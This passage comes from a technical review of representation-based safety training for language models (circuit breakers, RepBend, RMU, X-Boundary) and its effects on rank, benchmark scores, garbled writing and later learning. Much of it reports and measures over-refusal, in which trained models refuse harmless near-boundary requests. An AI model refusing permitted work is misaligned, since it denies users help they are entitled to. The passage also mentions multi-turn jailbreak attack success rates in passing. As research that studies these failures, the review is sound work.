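The gains from lower isotropy were small, all below 1.3 points and most below one. The new method also had two more settings to tune than the baseline, which gave it an advantage. So the experiment is stronger evidence that isotropy is unnecessary than that anisotropy helps.

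*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) shows mathematically that isotropy conflicts with tight clusters and with linear classifiers. Isotropy requires equal variance in every direction, but moving two clusters apart adds variance along the line between them. A model that separates harmful from harmless requests more clearly will tend to become less isotropic for that reason alone.

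The strongest evidence linking rank and anisotropy to capability came from small Pythia models, which get worse towards the end of pretraining. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports that anisotropy in their last layer rises abruptly at about the point where performance stalls. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested whether the geometry causes the decline. They trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched Pythia-14M in everything except the arrangement of its attention layers. Its representations didn't collapse, and its performance didn't get worse. When they trained it on less data with smaller batches, its effective rank fell much lower, but its loss still didn't rise.

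These ranks describe the unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Kulkarni and colleagues, who trained 108 models in all, with 4 to 75 million parameters, also measured the hidden states of the last layer. A higher effective rank of the hidden states was associated with a higher loss (rank correlation 0.77), but after they controlled for model size and training settings, the correlation was −0.12 and not statistically significant. They conclude that geometry mostly reflects training choices such as batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small).

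Work on the optimiser, the rule that updates a model's weights, supports the same conclusion. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* cites a 2025 study by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk that traced the shared shift in vocabulary vectors to one component of Adam, a standard optimiser. If so, some of the anisotropy in language models is a by-product of how developers train them. But none of these experiments used representation reshaping, and the models were far smaller than those in the safety studies.

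### How separation lowers pooled rank

Safety training creates another problem for measuring rank on a mixture of harmful and harmless texts. Suppose hidden states have 100 dimensions and that, before training, both kinds of text form the same cloud, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The effective rank and the participation ratio are both 100. Training then moves every harmful state to a single point 20 units from the centre of the harmless cloud and leaves the harmless states unchanged.

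If half the sample is harmful, the pooled covariance has two parts. The spread within the groups averages 0.5 in each direction, because the harmless states have a variance of 1 and the harmful ones now have none. The distance between the groups adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 20² = 100 along the line that joins them. The eigenvalues are therefore 100.5 once and 0.5 ninety-nine times, with a total of 150. The participation ratio is

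150² / (100.5² + 99 × 0.5²) = 2.2

For the effective rank, the largest eigenvalue has a share of 0.67 and each of the others a share of 1/300, so

exp(−0.67·ln 0.67 + 0.33·ln 300) = 8.6

Both measures have fallen by more than 90%, but no harmless state has moved. The next table compares this case with two others.

| What training does to the harmful states | Pooled effective rank | Pooled participation ratio | Effective rank of harmless states |
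|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moves them 20 units away and keeps their spread | 19.4 | 3.9 | 100 |
| Collapses them to a point 20 units away | 8.6 | 2.2 | 100 |
| Collapses them to a point at the harmless centre | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most of the fall comes from the two groups moving apart. When the harmful states move away but keep their full spread, the pooled effective rank drops to 19.4 even though neither group has lost a dimension. The last row shows the opposite error. The harmful states have collapsed completely, but both pooled measures stay at 100 because the harmless states still fill every direction equally.

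Pooled effective rank also depends on the mix of texts. If only a tenth of the sample is harmful, collapse to a point 20 units away gives a pooled effective rank of 47 instead of 8.6, though the model is the same. Readers can therefore learn little from a pooled figure unless the researcher also reports the mix and the rank of each group.

This problem is likely in practice, because RepBend increased the distance between harmful and harmless states, and circuit breakers often greatly increased the norm of harmful states. Either change can lower the pooled rank without affecting ordinary requests.

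### When a fall in rank is still a warning

Rank has a better record in vision, where Garrido and colleagues found that it could predict how well self-supervised image models would do on later tasks. A measure that needs no labels is especially valuable there because developers often use self-supervised training when labels are expensive or the eventual task is unknown, as Balestriero and colleagues note. Researchers also commonly judge image models by freezing them and training a linear classifier on their hidden states, so lost directions directly lower the score. In a language model, however, the later layers train with the earlier ones and can adapt to an uneven spectrum.

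A sharp fall in rank on harmless text alone would be harder to dismiss, because separation between harmful and harmless texts couldn't explain it. The retain loss is supposed to keep the model's states on harmless text in place, and their rank can't change unless they move. A fall would therefore prove that the retain loss had failed to do this, but not that the model had lost any ability. A stable rank would be less informative, because the states could have rotated or shifted without changing it.

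How fast and how far rank falls may also matter. Pythia-14M's decline coincided with an abrupt drop in the rank of its unembedding matrix, whereas the model that Kulkarni and colleagues trained on less data collapsed gradually and kept its performance. Some of their smallest models did well despite extremely low rank, but got much worse after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Ordinary tests on the full-precision models would have missed this weakness. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend using geometry to diagnose training, alongside capability tests, and comparing only models with matched training settings.

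## Whether harmless requests are left untouched

Circuit breakers leave responses to ordinary requests almost unchanged, but they can badly impair responses to harmless requests that look harmful. In one experiment on Llama-3-8B, they lowered scores on MMLU and school mathematics by less than a point each, but the model refused about four times as many of these harmless-but-suspicious requests as before. Other methods are less predictable, and one released model often broke down partway through simple sums.

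### Released models on ordinary questions

Simko and colleagues ran four versions of Llama-3-8B through lm-eval, a widely used testing program: the original model, their own triplet-trained version, and the circuit-breaker and RepBend versions published by those methods' developers. Scores are in percent.

| Test | How the model answers | Original | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
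| ARC-Easy (school science) | Multiple choice | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 57.8 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 63.7 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 63.9 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | Multiple choice | 36.2 | 37.0 | 41.0 | 40.8 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct options | Multiple choice | 51.7 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | Writing | 46.4 | 48.2 | 2.1 | 45.7 |
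| GSM8K | Writing | 75.4 | 75.4 | 49.1 | 74.3 |

Circuit breakers changed scores by less than two points, and the largest change was a gain. The triplet model also lost little performance, dropping about one point on GSM8K.

RepBend is the exception. When the model trained with it had to write out answers, it solved 647 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, down from 994, and its TruthfulQA score fell almost to zero. Multiple-choice tests alone would have shown only a 3.5-point loss on MMLU, along with gains on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

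Simko and colleagues print some of the failed answers. One problem asks for the total number of insects in a garden with 50 ants and half as many bugs. The model restated the problem and set up half of 50 as a calculation, but instead of the result it produced meaningless syllables, with "illet" repeated among them. Yousefpour and colleagues show the same fragment filling the model's replies to requests for instructions on making sarin. A harmless arithmetic problem thus seems able to push the model into the disrupted state that training created for harmful answers.

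### How multiple-choice scoring hides broken writing

A multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to write anything. For an MMLU question, the testing program compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Suppose a damaged model gives 90% to a meaningless token, 6% to A, 2% to B and 1% each to C and D. The program records A, which may well be correct, although the model would start its answer with the meaningless token nine times out of ten.

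Written answers also give the model many more chances to fail. RepBend's GSM8K score is 65% of the original model's. If a solution takes 100 tokens, a 0.43% chance of breaking down at each token is enough to produce that loss (0.9957^100 ≈ 0.65), but it would affect fewer than one in 200 single-token answers. Once the model has written a meaningless token, it also has to continue from it, whereas a multiple-choice test always supplies sensible text.

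The rise in multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores may be a side effect of the safety training. Simko and colleagues suggest that models trained to reject harmful content also reject untruthful content, which is often harmful. A model that assigns less probability to dubious claims will rank the false options lower, whether or not it can still write a true answer.

The breakdown doesn't affect every model trained with RepBend. On Mistral-7B, Simko and colleagues found that RepBend left GSM8K (42.2, up from 41.8) and MMLU almost unchanged and lowered the score for written TruthfulQA answers by 3.9 points. Yousefpour and colleagues had expected Mistral to produce more garbled text than Llama-3, because it started out less safe and needed stronger safety training. But they trained Llama-3 for 50% longer than Mistral, and RepBend's loss keeps changing a model's representations for as long as training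 continues.

An experiment by Simko and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained Llama-3 with a loss much like RepBend's but with a finite margin, so that the loss could stop pushing once the margin was reached. After 1,100 steps, the model scored 73.8 on GSM8K and 45.3 on written TruthfulQA answers, close to the original model's scores. They also used different distance measures and gave the KL term three times the weight it has in RepBend, so the margin may not be the only reason the scores stayed close.

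### RepBend and RMU in another evaluation

Yousefpour and colleagues didn't find this damage in their own tests of RepBend. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, including a version they trained with RMU on harmful requests. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the rest are percentages.

| Test | Original | Released circuit breakers | RepBend | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.84 | 7.71 | 7.71 | 4.01 |
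| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 58.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 62.3 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 45.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.8 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.5 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 73.5 |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | 56.3 | 55.1 | 52.4 | 46.0 |

Here RepBend loses 1.5 points on GSM8K instead of 26. Sampling error can't explain the gap. All the GSM8K scores in the paper are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions and a standard error of about 3 points. The two results for RepBend differ by 24 points. The original model scored about the same in both evaluations, so the test was probably about equally hard in both.

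The remaining explanations are the prompts and the model file. Yousefpour and colleagues used a different testing program, Safety-eval, and testing programs differ in how they present a question, such as whether they mark it as a turn in a conversation. RepBend's retain loss used chat data, so it may not have protected the model on text in other formats. The published model may also differ from the one in the paper. Neither paper shows which explanation is right, and the released Llama-3 model is best treated as unreliable until someone runs both programs on it.

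Even in the RepBend paper's own evaluation, the method lowered scores by about 3.5 points on difficult reasoning and 4 on programming, which is more than one would expect from the near-zero change on MT-Bench.

RMU did far more damage than RepBend. It halved the conversation score and lowered the difficult reasoning score by 17 points, but GSM8K, the test that revealed RepBend's damage, fell by only one point. On Mistral-7B, RMU lowered every score in the table, including GSM8K by 10 points.

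RMU can probably do better than this. Yousefpour and colleagues gave its retain loss a weight of 3, while Dang and colleagues used 1,200 in their work on unlearning. If both groups scaled the loss in the same way, the penalty for disturbing harmless states was 400 times weaker. Zou and colleagues had also struggled to apply RMU to harmful requests on Llama-3.

Even when used for unlearning, its intended purpose, RMU disrupts some ordinary words that also occur in harmless questions. A single word from the forgotten texts can therefore make an unlearned model misbehave on a harmless question, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* likens to an accidental backdoor. A benchmark will miss this unless its questions contain such words.

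### Near-boundary requests

Lu and colleagues retrained circuit breakers to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. They compared this with three methods that train the model's output text: fine-tuning on refusals, DPO with refusals as the preferred answers, and gradient ascent on harmful answers. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. PHTest, like OR-Bench, is a collection of near-boundary requests. The last column gives the success rate of ActorAttack, one of three multi-turn attacks they tried.

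| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | OR-Bench refused | PHTest refused | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 79.1 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 58.5 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 68.2 | 76.2 | 22.0 | 57.3 | 19.5 |
| DPO | 68.0 | 75.6 | 17.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.3 | 77.9 | 13.3 | 35.3 | 38.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 67.7 | 78.5 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 |
| X-Boundary | 67.9 | 78.7 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 16.5 |

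Circuit breakers lowered scores on both MMLU and GSM8K by 0.6 points, but refusals rose by 28 points on OR-Bench and 38 on PHTest. We would expect this from the argument from shared weights.

Lu and colleagues' training data may have made over-refusal worse than usual. Each message in a multi-turn attack can look fairly innocent, so a model that learns to disrupt its answers to such messages could easily disrupt its answers to innocent ones too. But Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker model, which wasn't trained on that data, has a similar problem. Yousefpour and colleagues tested it on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes innocent requests phrased like attacks. The original Llama-3 complied with 92% of these prompts and the circuit-breaker model with 52%.

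By contrast, the released model scored 85.8% on XSTest, which was part of its retain set, compared with 85.1% for the original. A developer who tested over-refusal only on XSTest would have found no increase.

RepBend can have a similar side effect. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Yousefpour and colleagues found that MMLU and MT-Bench scores rose very slightly, but compliance with the harmless WildJailbreak prompts fell from 98.8% to 82.8%. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance barely changed, from 100% to 99.6%. A larger model may distinguish harmful from harmless requests more easily, but the two models come from different families, so the comparison is weak evidence that size matters.

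### How much is specific to representation reshaping

Much of this over-refusal comes with safety training of any kind. The next table averages the refusal rates that Lu and colleagues report on four tests (XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest).

| Model | Original | Refusal fine-tuning | DPO | Gradient ascent | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4 | 37.2 | 26.7 | 18.6 | 34.8 | 14.8 |
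| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 46.7 | 22.8 | 70.4 | 31.1 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 45.9 | 30.5 | 49.0 | 45.6 | 19.8 |

Refusal fine-tuning produced more over-refusal than circuit breakers on all three models, by nearly 16 points on Qwen but by less than 3 on the other two, and it gave less protection against ActorAttack. DPO produced less over-refusal than circuit breakers, but on Qwen and Mistral it also let through more than twice as many of these attacks. The comparison is fairest on Llama-3, where DPO and circuit breakers gave almost the same protection, because a method that changes the model less can be expected to do less damage. On that model, DPO had a lower over-refusal rate (26.7% versus 34.8%) but a larger loss on GSM8K (3.5 points versus 0.6).

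Which method refuses more also depends on the type of near-boundary request. Circuit breakers refused 36, 34 and 55% of OR-Bench requests across the three models, compared with 22, 29 and 29% for refusal fine-tuning. On OKTest, circuit breakers refused less often than refusal fine-tuning for all three models, so a study that used only one of these tests could favor either method.

The two methods differ most clearly on ordinary tasks. Refusal fine-tuning lowered GSM8K by 3 to 4 points on each model and HumanEval, a programming test, by 4 to 7. Under circuit breakers, neither score fell by more than 1.3 points on any model. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a loss of 5 points is about eight problems, but refusal fine-tuning lowered the score on all three models. Circuit breakers seem to preserve ordinary abilities better than refusal fine-tuning does, without causing more over-refusal on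 average.

Training on the output text also causes over-refusal, and *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the weight changes that different training examples would cause. Examples that teach a model to refuse harmful prompts all change the weights in much the same way. On Llama-2-7B, ten directions accounted for 78% of the total squared size of these changes, compared with 29% when the model learned helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

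Part of this similarity arises because refusals are worded alike. Pairing ordinary prompts with the same refusals gave a share of 57%, but something about the harmful prompts adds to the similarity.

These repeated changes then spill over. Let the refusal margin of a near-boundary request be

m = ln P(refusal) − ln P(helpful answer)

A small training step on harmful prompts raises m if the step is better aligned with learning to refuse the near-boundary request than with learning to answer it. A sufficient condition for this held for 70 to 84% of the near-boundary requests tested on three models. The predicted changes in m correlated only moderately (0.24 to 0.37) with the actual changes, so the formula captures part of the effect at best. The mechanism is the same as in the spillover between hidden states, except that here a step on one text changes the probabilities of answers to another.

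### What reduces over-refusal

X-Boundary's extra term, which separates refusals from near-boundary requests, removed most of the increase in refusals. On Llama-3, the average refusal rate was 14.8%, compared with 34.8% for circuit breakers and 9.4% for the original model. The rate on OR-Bench returned to the original 8%, but the rate on PHTest was still twice what it was before training. X-Boundary protected the models almost as well as circuit breakers did. ActorAttack succeeded equally often against both on Llama-3, and only one or two percentage points more often against X-Boundary on the other two models.

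Changing the training set and settings can also greatly reduce over-refusal, even with the plain circuit-breaker loss. Yousefpour and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3 with their own data, which included harmless prompts from a collection with many attack-like phrasings. Their version complied with 89% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, against 52% for the released model, and average attack success rates were about the same (8.6% and 8.0%). The comparison somewhat favors their version, because some of its training data also came from WildJailbreak. Still, the 37-point gap between two models trained with the same loss shows that the loss alone doesn't determine how much a model over-refuses.

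Removing RepBend's KL term on harmless text made the model do worse on XSTest, but giving the term too much weight let more harmful requests succeed.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses a great deal, on 500 examples, 100 of them near-boundary requests with helpful answers. Compliance on the hard part of OR-Bench rose from 26% to 66%. A more elaborate method, GOAL, raised it to 77%, so most of the gain came from the examples. GOAL removes from each near-boundary update the ten directions that dominate the updates for harmful prompts, and it adds a contrastive loss that pushes the hidden states of near-boundary and harmful prompts apart. Compliance reached 69% with the contrastive loss alone and 72% with the removal of directions alone.

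The gain extended to CoCoNot, which supplied no training examples. Compliance there rose from 72% to 88% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 90% with GOAL. On a benchmark of harmful requests, all three models gave safe answers 96% of the time.

The original model refused nearly three quarters of the hard OR-Bench requests and the GOAL model refused fewer than a quarter, yet both scored 46.8% on MMLU. MMLU is therefore almost useless for detecting whether over-refusal has increased or decreased.

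Refusal rates miss some failures, because a model can give a bad answer without refusing. Three people rated answers from the fine-tuned Llama-2 models to 200 near-boundary requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model avoided refusing 78.5% of the time, but only 66.5% of its answers were both helpful and correct. With GOAL, the figures were 90% and 76%. The gap between the two rates could be much larger for circuit breakers, because a judge that looks only for refusals could count garbled answers, like those Wertheizer and colleagues found, as compliance.

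### Where near-boundary requests separate from harmful ones

The choice of layer should affect how much harmless text a safety loss disturbs if some layers separate harmful from near-boundary requests better than others. Chen and colleagues ran 300 harmful, 300 near-boundary and 300 plainly harmless requests through Llama-2-7B-Chat and plotted the hidden state of each request's last token along the two directions of greatest variance. The harmful and near-boundary requests formed visibly different groups at layer 13 of 32, but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with the groups apart at layer 14.

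This could help explain over-refusal after representation reshaping. RepBend and the triplet method start pushing harmful states away at layer 20, and circuit breakers act at layers 10 and 20. In Llama-2, at least, most of those layers come after the point where the two groups look most distinct. A loss that acts where the groups overlap has to separate nearby states, so it is more likely to move both groups.

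However, two groups can overlap in a plot of two directions and still be easy to separate using the other 4,094. The directions along which representations vary most often matter little for a task, as the SciQ results for Pythia and OLMo-2 showed. The groups also came from different datasets, so some of the separation at layer 13 may reflect style or length instead of harmfulness.

Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of layers by applying GOAL to different parts of Llama-2-7B. The table shows compliance with the hard OR-Bench requests.

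| Layers trained | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | 62 |
| 13 only | 53 |
| 12–22 | 77 |
| 14–24 | 62 |
| 23–32 | 56 |
| All 32 | 77 |

Training layers 12 to 22 worked as well as training the whole model, while starting two layers later did 15 points worse. Training layer 13 alone did worst, though a single layer also has far fewer weights to adjust. This supports training a block of layers that begins before the two groups start to merge. However, GOAL mainly trains the output text, and its contrastive loss applies only at the last layer. No one seems to have run the same comparison with circuit breakers or RepBend. Moving their loss to earlier layers might reduce over-refusal but could also weaken the protection, since Yousefpour and colleagues found that RepBend resisted attacks best when its loss acted on the later layers.

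## Whether lost rank goes with lost ability to learn

Only one study, by Liu and colleagues, seems to have tested whether a language model that loses rank during post-training also becomes worse at learning. They found that the two occur together, but their safety stage was ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, and their published numbers don't show that the lost rank was the cause. Nobody seems to have published measurements of effective rank before and after training with circuit breakers, RepBend or RMU, or of how well the trained models learn an unrelated task.

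### The test on a new task

Liu and colleagues put open models through chains of fine-tuning stages in four orders:

- general instructions, mathematics, code, refusals
- general instructions, long step-by-step reasoning, preference training similar to DPO
- refusals, general instructions, a specialist domain
- general instructions, code, mathematics

The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, with low-rank adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices. The adapters had rank 16 and an α of 32, a ratio that doubled each adapter's output. With dropout of 0.05, training ignored a random 5% of the adapter's inputs at each step.

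After every stage, they ran the same 12,000 texts through the model. Each text was a prompt with a fixed answer, and the set was balanced across general instructions, mathematics, code, refusals, long reasoning and factual text. The model processed these answers instead of generating its own, so changes in its hidden states couldn't come from changes in the text.

They then fine-tuned the model from each stage on a task that wasn't in the chain, with the same small budget each time. The score after this training measures plasticity. The paper doesn't name the task or give the size of the budget.

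The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B in the first order, with effective rank divided by the model's width. Output entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its next-token probabilities. The last row is for a short extra stage of general instructions, called a refresh.

| After this stage | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Output entropy | New-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
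| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.13 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| Refusals | 0.58 | 0.19 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | 0.64 | 0.14 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

Over the first four stages, the model's score on the tasks it was being trained for rose overall, while its score on the new task fell by 10 points. A developer who looked only at the scores on the trained tasks would have missed this drop. The paper calls the rise on the trained tasks monotonic, but that score dips from 67.5 to 66.9 at the code stage.

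### Rank or accumulated training

Across the first five rows, the new-task score has a correlation of 0.993 with effective rank and −0.985 with the number of stages completed, so these rows can't separate the effect of lost rank from that of accumulated fine-tuning. The refusal stage comes last, so its effect is mixed with those of the earlier stages. Results for the order that starts with refusals would help separate them, but the paper includes no table for that order.

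The refresh row is more informative, because it adds a stage and the new-task score goes up. A straight line through the first five rows, based on the number of stages, predicts a score of about 59 for this row, while a line based on effective rank predicts 65.0. The actual score was 65.2. This is the best evidence in the paper that rank tracks plasticity. It doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the refresh also restored output entropy and lowered anisotropy, and practice on general instructions could help with a new task directly.

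Rank doesn't explain everything in the table either. The mathematics and refusal stages each lowered it by 0.05, but the new-task score fell by 2.6 points after mathematics and 4.2 after refusals. Output entropy fell more than twice as much during the refusal stage as during the mathematics stage. A model that has become very confident in a few stock openings may need more training to write something else, whatever the rank of its hidden states.

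Liu and colleagues describe a regression that could weigh these explanations against each other. It predicts the new-task score from rank, anisotropy, output entropy and other measures, and they say it should show whether these improve the prediction beyond the current task score and validation loss. They don't give its coefficients or confidence intervals. Apart from the refresh, they show their attempts to raise rank only in plots. These attempts include mixing 5 to 20% of earlier data into each stage and penalising alignment between hidden states.

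Another table gives five models' scores on new tasks, averaged over three runs. For every model, the score is lowest in the safety column, 7.8 to 9.3 points below the general column. If the columns show what each model had just been trained on, this would be good evidence that refusal training reduces the ability to learn new tasks more than other training does. But the caption is ambiguous, and the columns may instead show what each model had to learn next.

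### An implausibly high starting rank

The base model's effective rank of 0.74 is hard to reconcile with other researchers' findings. Qwen2.5-1.5B has hidden states with 1,536 entries, so 0.74 means about 1,140 directions in use. If the covariance eigenvalues fell as 1/i, a typical pattern for language models, the effective rank would be about 0.15. If a single direction accounted for half the variance, the effective rank couldn't exceed 0.05, even if the rest were spread evenly over the other directions. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that the first few directions account for the overwhelming majority of the variance in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

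One possible explanation is that Liu and colleagues computed the entropy from singular values, as *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) does for game-playing agents, even though their formula uses covariance eigenvalues. Using singular values flattens the spectrum, so the same 1/i pattern would give 0.78. The downward trend would remain, but the figures couldn't be compared with those from papers that use eigenvalues.

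Other details in the paper also need explaining. It measures how far each adapter reuses the directions of earlier ones, but reports an overlap of 0.24 for the first stage, when there was no earlier adapter. The text describes a single training sequence on one 7-billion-parameter model as a check on scale, but the table of five models gives three-run averages in every column for two models of that size. Until someone repeats the experiment, its numbers are better treated as a reason to look for the effect than as an estimate of its size.

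### Why lost variance could slow learning

A plausible explanation for the result is that gradient descent learns slowly from directions in which the hidden states vary little. Suppose a new task depends on one such direction, and gradient descent trains a linear layer to read it. With a squared-error loss, each step multiplies the remaining error along that direction by 1 − ησ², where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the hidden states in that direction. With η = 0.1, less than 1% of the error remains after 50 steps if the variance is 1, but 95% remains if earlier training has shrunk the variance to 0.01. The hidden states still contain the information in the second case, but a short training run ends before the model can use it.

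Xiao and colleagues derived a similar rule for models that relearn material after unlearning it. After T steps, the share of the unlearning that relearning has reversed along direction k is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

for some constant c. Their measurements fit this pattern. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the directions with the most variance, and much less along the others.

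But the rule is about the particular directions a task needs, while effective rank summarises all directions. Training could lower effective rank by shrinking directions that no later task uses, or leave it unchanged while shrinking one that a later task needs. A real model can also amplify a weak direction by changing earlier layers, which a single linear layer can't do.

### Why other researchers saw rank rise

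Li and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO raise effective rank, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues report. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

Centring probably doesn't explain the difference between the two papers' results, because both subtract the mean and define rank using the covariance eigenvalues. The choice of layer also seems unlikely to explain it, since Li and colleagues used the last layer and Liu and colleagues found the most collapse in the middle and late layers. The use of adapters could explain it. Liu and colleagues included a run with full fine-tuning to test this, but they give no numbers for it.

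The studies differ more in the texts they used. Li and colleagues used web passages, while Liu and colleagues pooled prompts and answers from six domains. Fine-tuning that moves the domains' representations apart can lower the pooled rank even if no domain loses a dimension, just as separating harmful from harmless texts does.

Token position may matter most. Li and colleagues took one hidden state per passage, from its last token, whereas Liu and colleagues sampled tokens throughout each text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, used every token, but during pretraining. They saw effective rank fall rapidly and stay low, while Li and colleagues saw it double or triple before falling. So in both pretraining and post-training, rank fell when researchers measured tokens throughout the text and rose, at least for a time, when they measured only the last. The models and data also differed,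 so token position is only a possible explanation. Computing both versions on one set of saved models would settle whether it is the right one.

Measuring the singular values of a model's weight matrices would not show whether its hidden states have lost rank. *GRRR* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning leave these values almost unchanged, but hidden states pass through many matrices, and their spectrum depends on how those matrices line up. Suppose two layers each stretch one direction by 2 and leave another unchanged, so that each matrix has singular values 2 and 1. If both layers stretch the same direction, the combined factors are 4 and 1, and a round cloud of inputs comes out with an effective rank of 1.25. If they stretch different directions, both combined factors are 2 and the effective rank is 2.

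### Plasticity without a change in rank

The link between rank and plasticity comes from research on small networks that learn a long series of tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found that networks trained on scrambled images of handwritten digits gradually got worse at learning. As they did, their effective rank fell, their weights grew and more of their units went dead, and each change explained part of the decline.

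Later work found that feature rank and plasticity can each fall without the other. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), one kind of network lost plasticity while the rank of its features stayed constant. The rank of the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves as the weights change, predicted the decline in plasticity. In the same study, keeping the weights small preserved plasticity, but feature rank sometimes fell anyway. A survey of reinforcement learning, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the link between rank and performance as less straightforward than researchers had assumed.

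Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran the most careful test on language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each rotation they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, though the larger ones improved at first. Weight size, inactive units and unusual attention patterns all changed during training, but none consistently tracked the decline. The paper's main results don't include effective rank.

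They also fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For a model with a billion parameters this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. A circuit-breaker run of 150 steps is far too short to cause this kind of slow wear. If representation reshaping harms plasticity, the cause is more likely to be what the loss does to the hidden states than the amount of extra training.

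Standard benchmarks may not reveal a reduced ability to learn. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that a model's loss at the end of pretraining doesn't fully predict how well it does after fine-tuning. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore perform differently once fine-tuned.

### Low rank from repetitive refusals

Refusal training may lower rank simply because refusals are repetitive. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied this in OLMo-2 1B using stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Stable rank is low whenever one direction dominates, however the other singular values are distributed. For squared singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 10/7, or 1.43, while the effective rank is 2.56.

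Labunets took the hidden state for each of 60 harmful prompts and subtracted the average hidden state for harmless ones. The resulting vectors had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. The rank can be this low even if the model represents harmful prompts differently from one another, because all the vectors share the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If the remaining variation is spread over many directions, stable rank is roughly 1 plus the ratio of that variation to the squared length of the shared part. A value of 2 would then mean that the harmful prompts differ from one another as much as they differ on average from harmless ones.

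How dominant the shared part becomes seems to depend a lot on the first word of the refusals. These first tokens can be recorded in a table with one row per training example and a single 1 in the column for that example's first token. The table's stable rank is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if the refusals are split evenly among 16 first tokens. The training signal at the last layer is calculated from this table, so repetitive openings tend to push every harmful prompt in the same direction.

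To test this, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. He compared the models when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied first tokens gave a higher stable rank, and removing the single refusal direction from the hidden states had less effect on refusals.

This offers another explanation for the rank lost in the refusal stage of Liu and colleagues' experiment. Some of the loss could come from the wording of the refusals and might disappear with more varied data. Liu and colleagues themselves say that refusal tuning produces strong "response-template directions". Labunets measured refusals and harmful answers, not plasticity, so it isn't known whether varied refusals would also protect later learning. They may help safety training last, since *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*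 (2026) argues that fixed refusals are a narrow habit that later fine-tuning on harmless data easily overwrites.

### Raising rank on purpose

If low rank causes poor performance, raising the rank should help. Zhang and colleagues raised it during pretraining by adding a loss term that trains the model to predict not only the next token but also the hidden state its own early layers will compute for that token. This kept effective rank higher and anisotropy lower than in ordinary pretraining.

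It also raised average scores on 13 benchmarks by 0.8, 2.1 and 2.7 points for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token) with 1.9, 3 and 9 billion parameters, respectively. The frozen 3-billion-parameter model's hidden states also worked better as sentence representations on 23 of 25 tasks, although the model's loss on ordinary text was about the same as before. So hidden states can become more useful without a visible change in the usual training loss.

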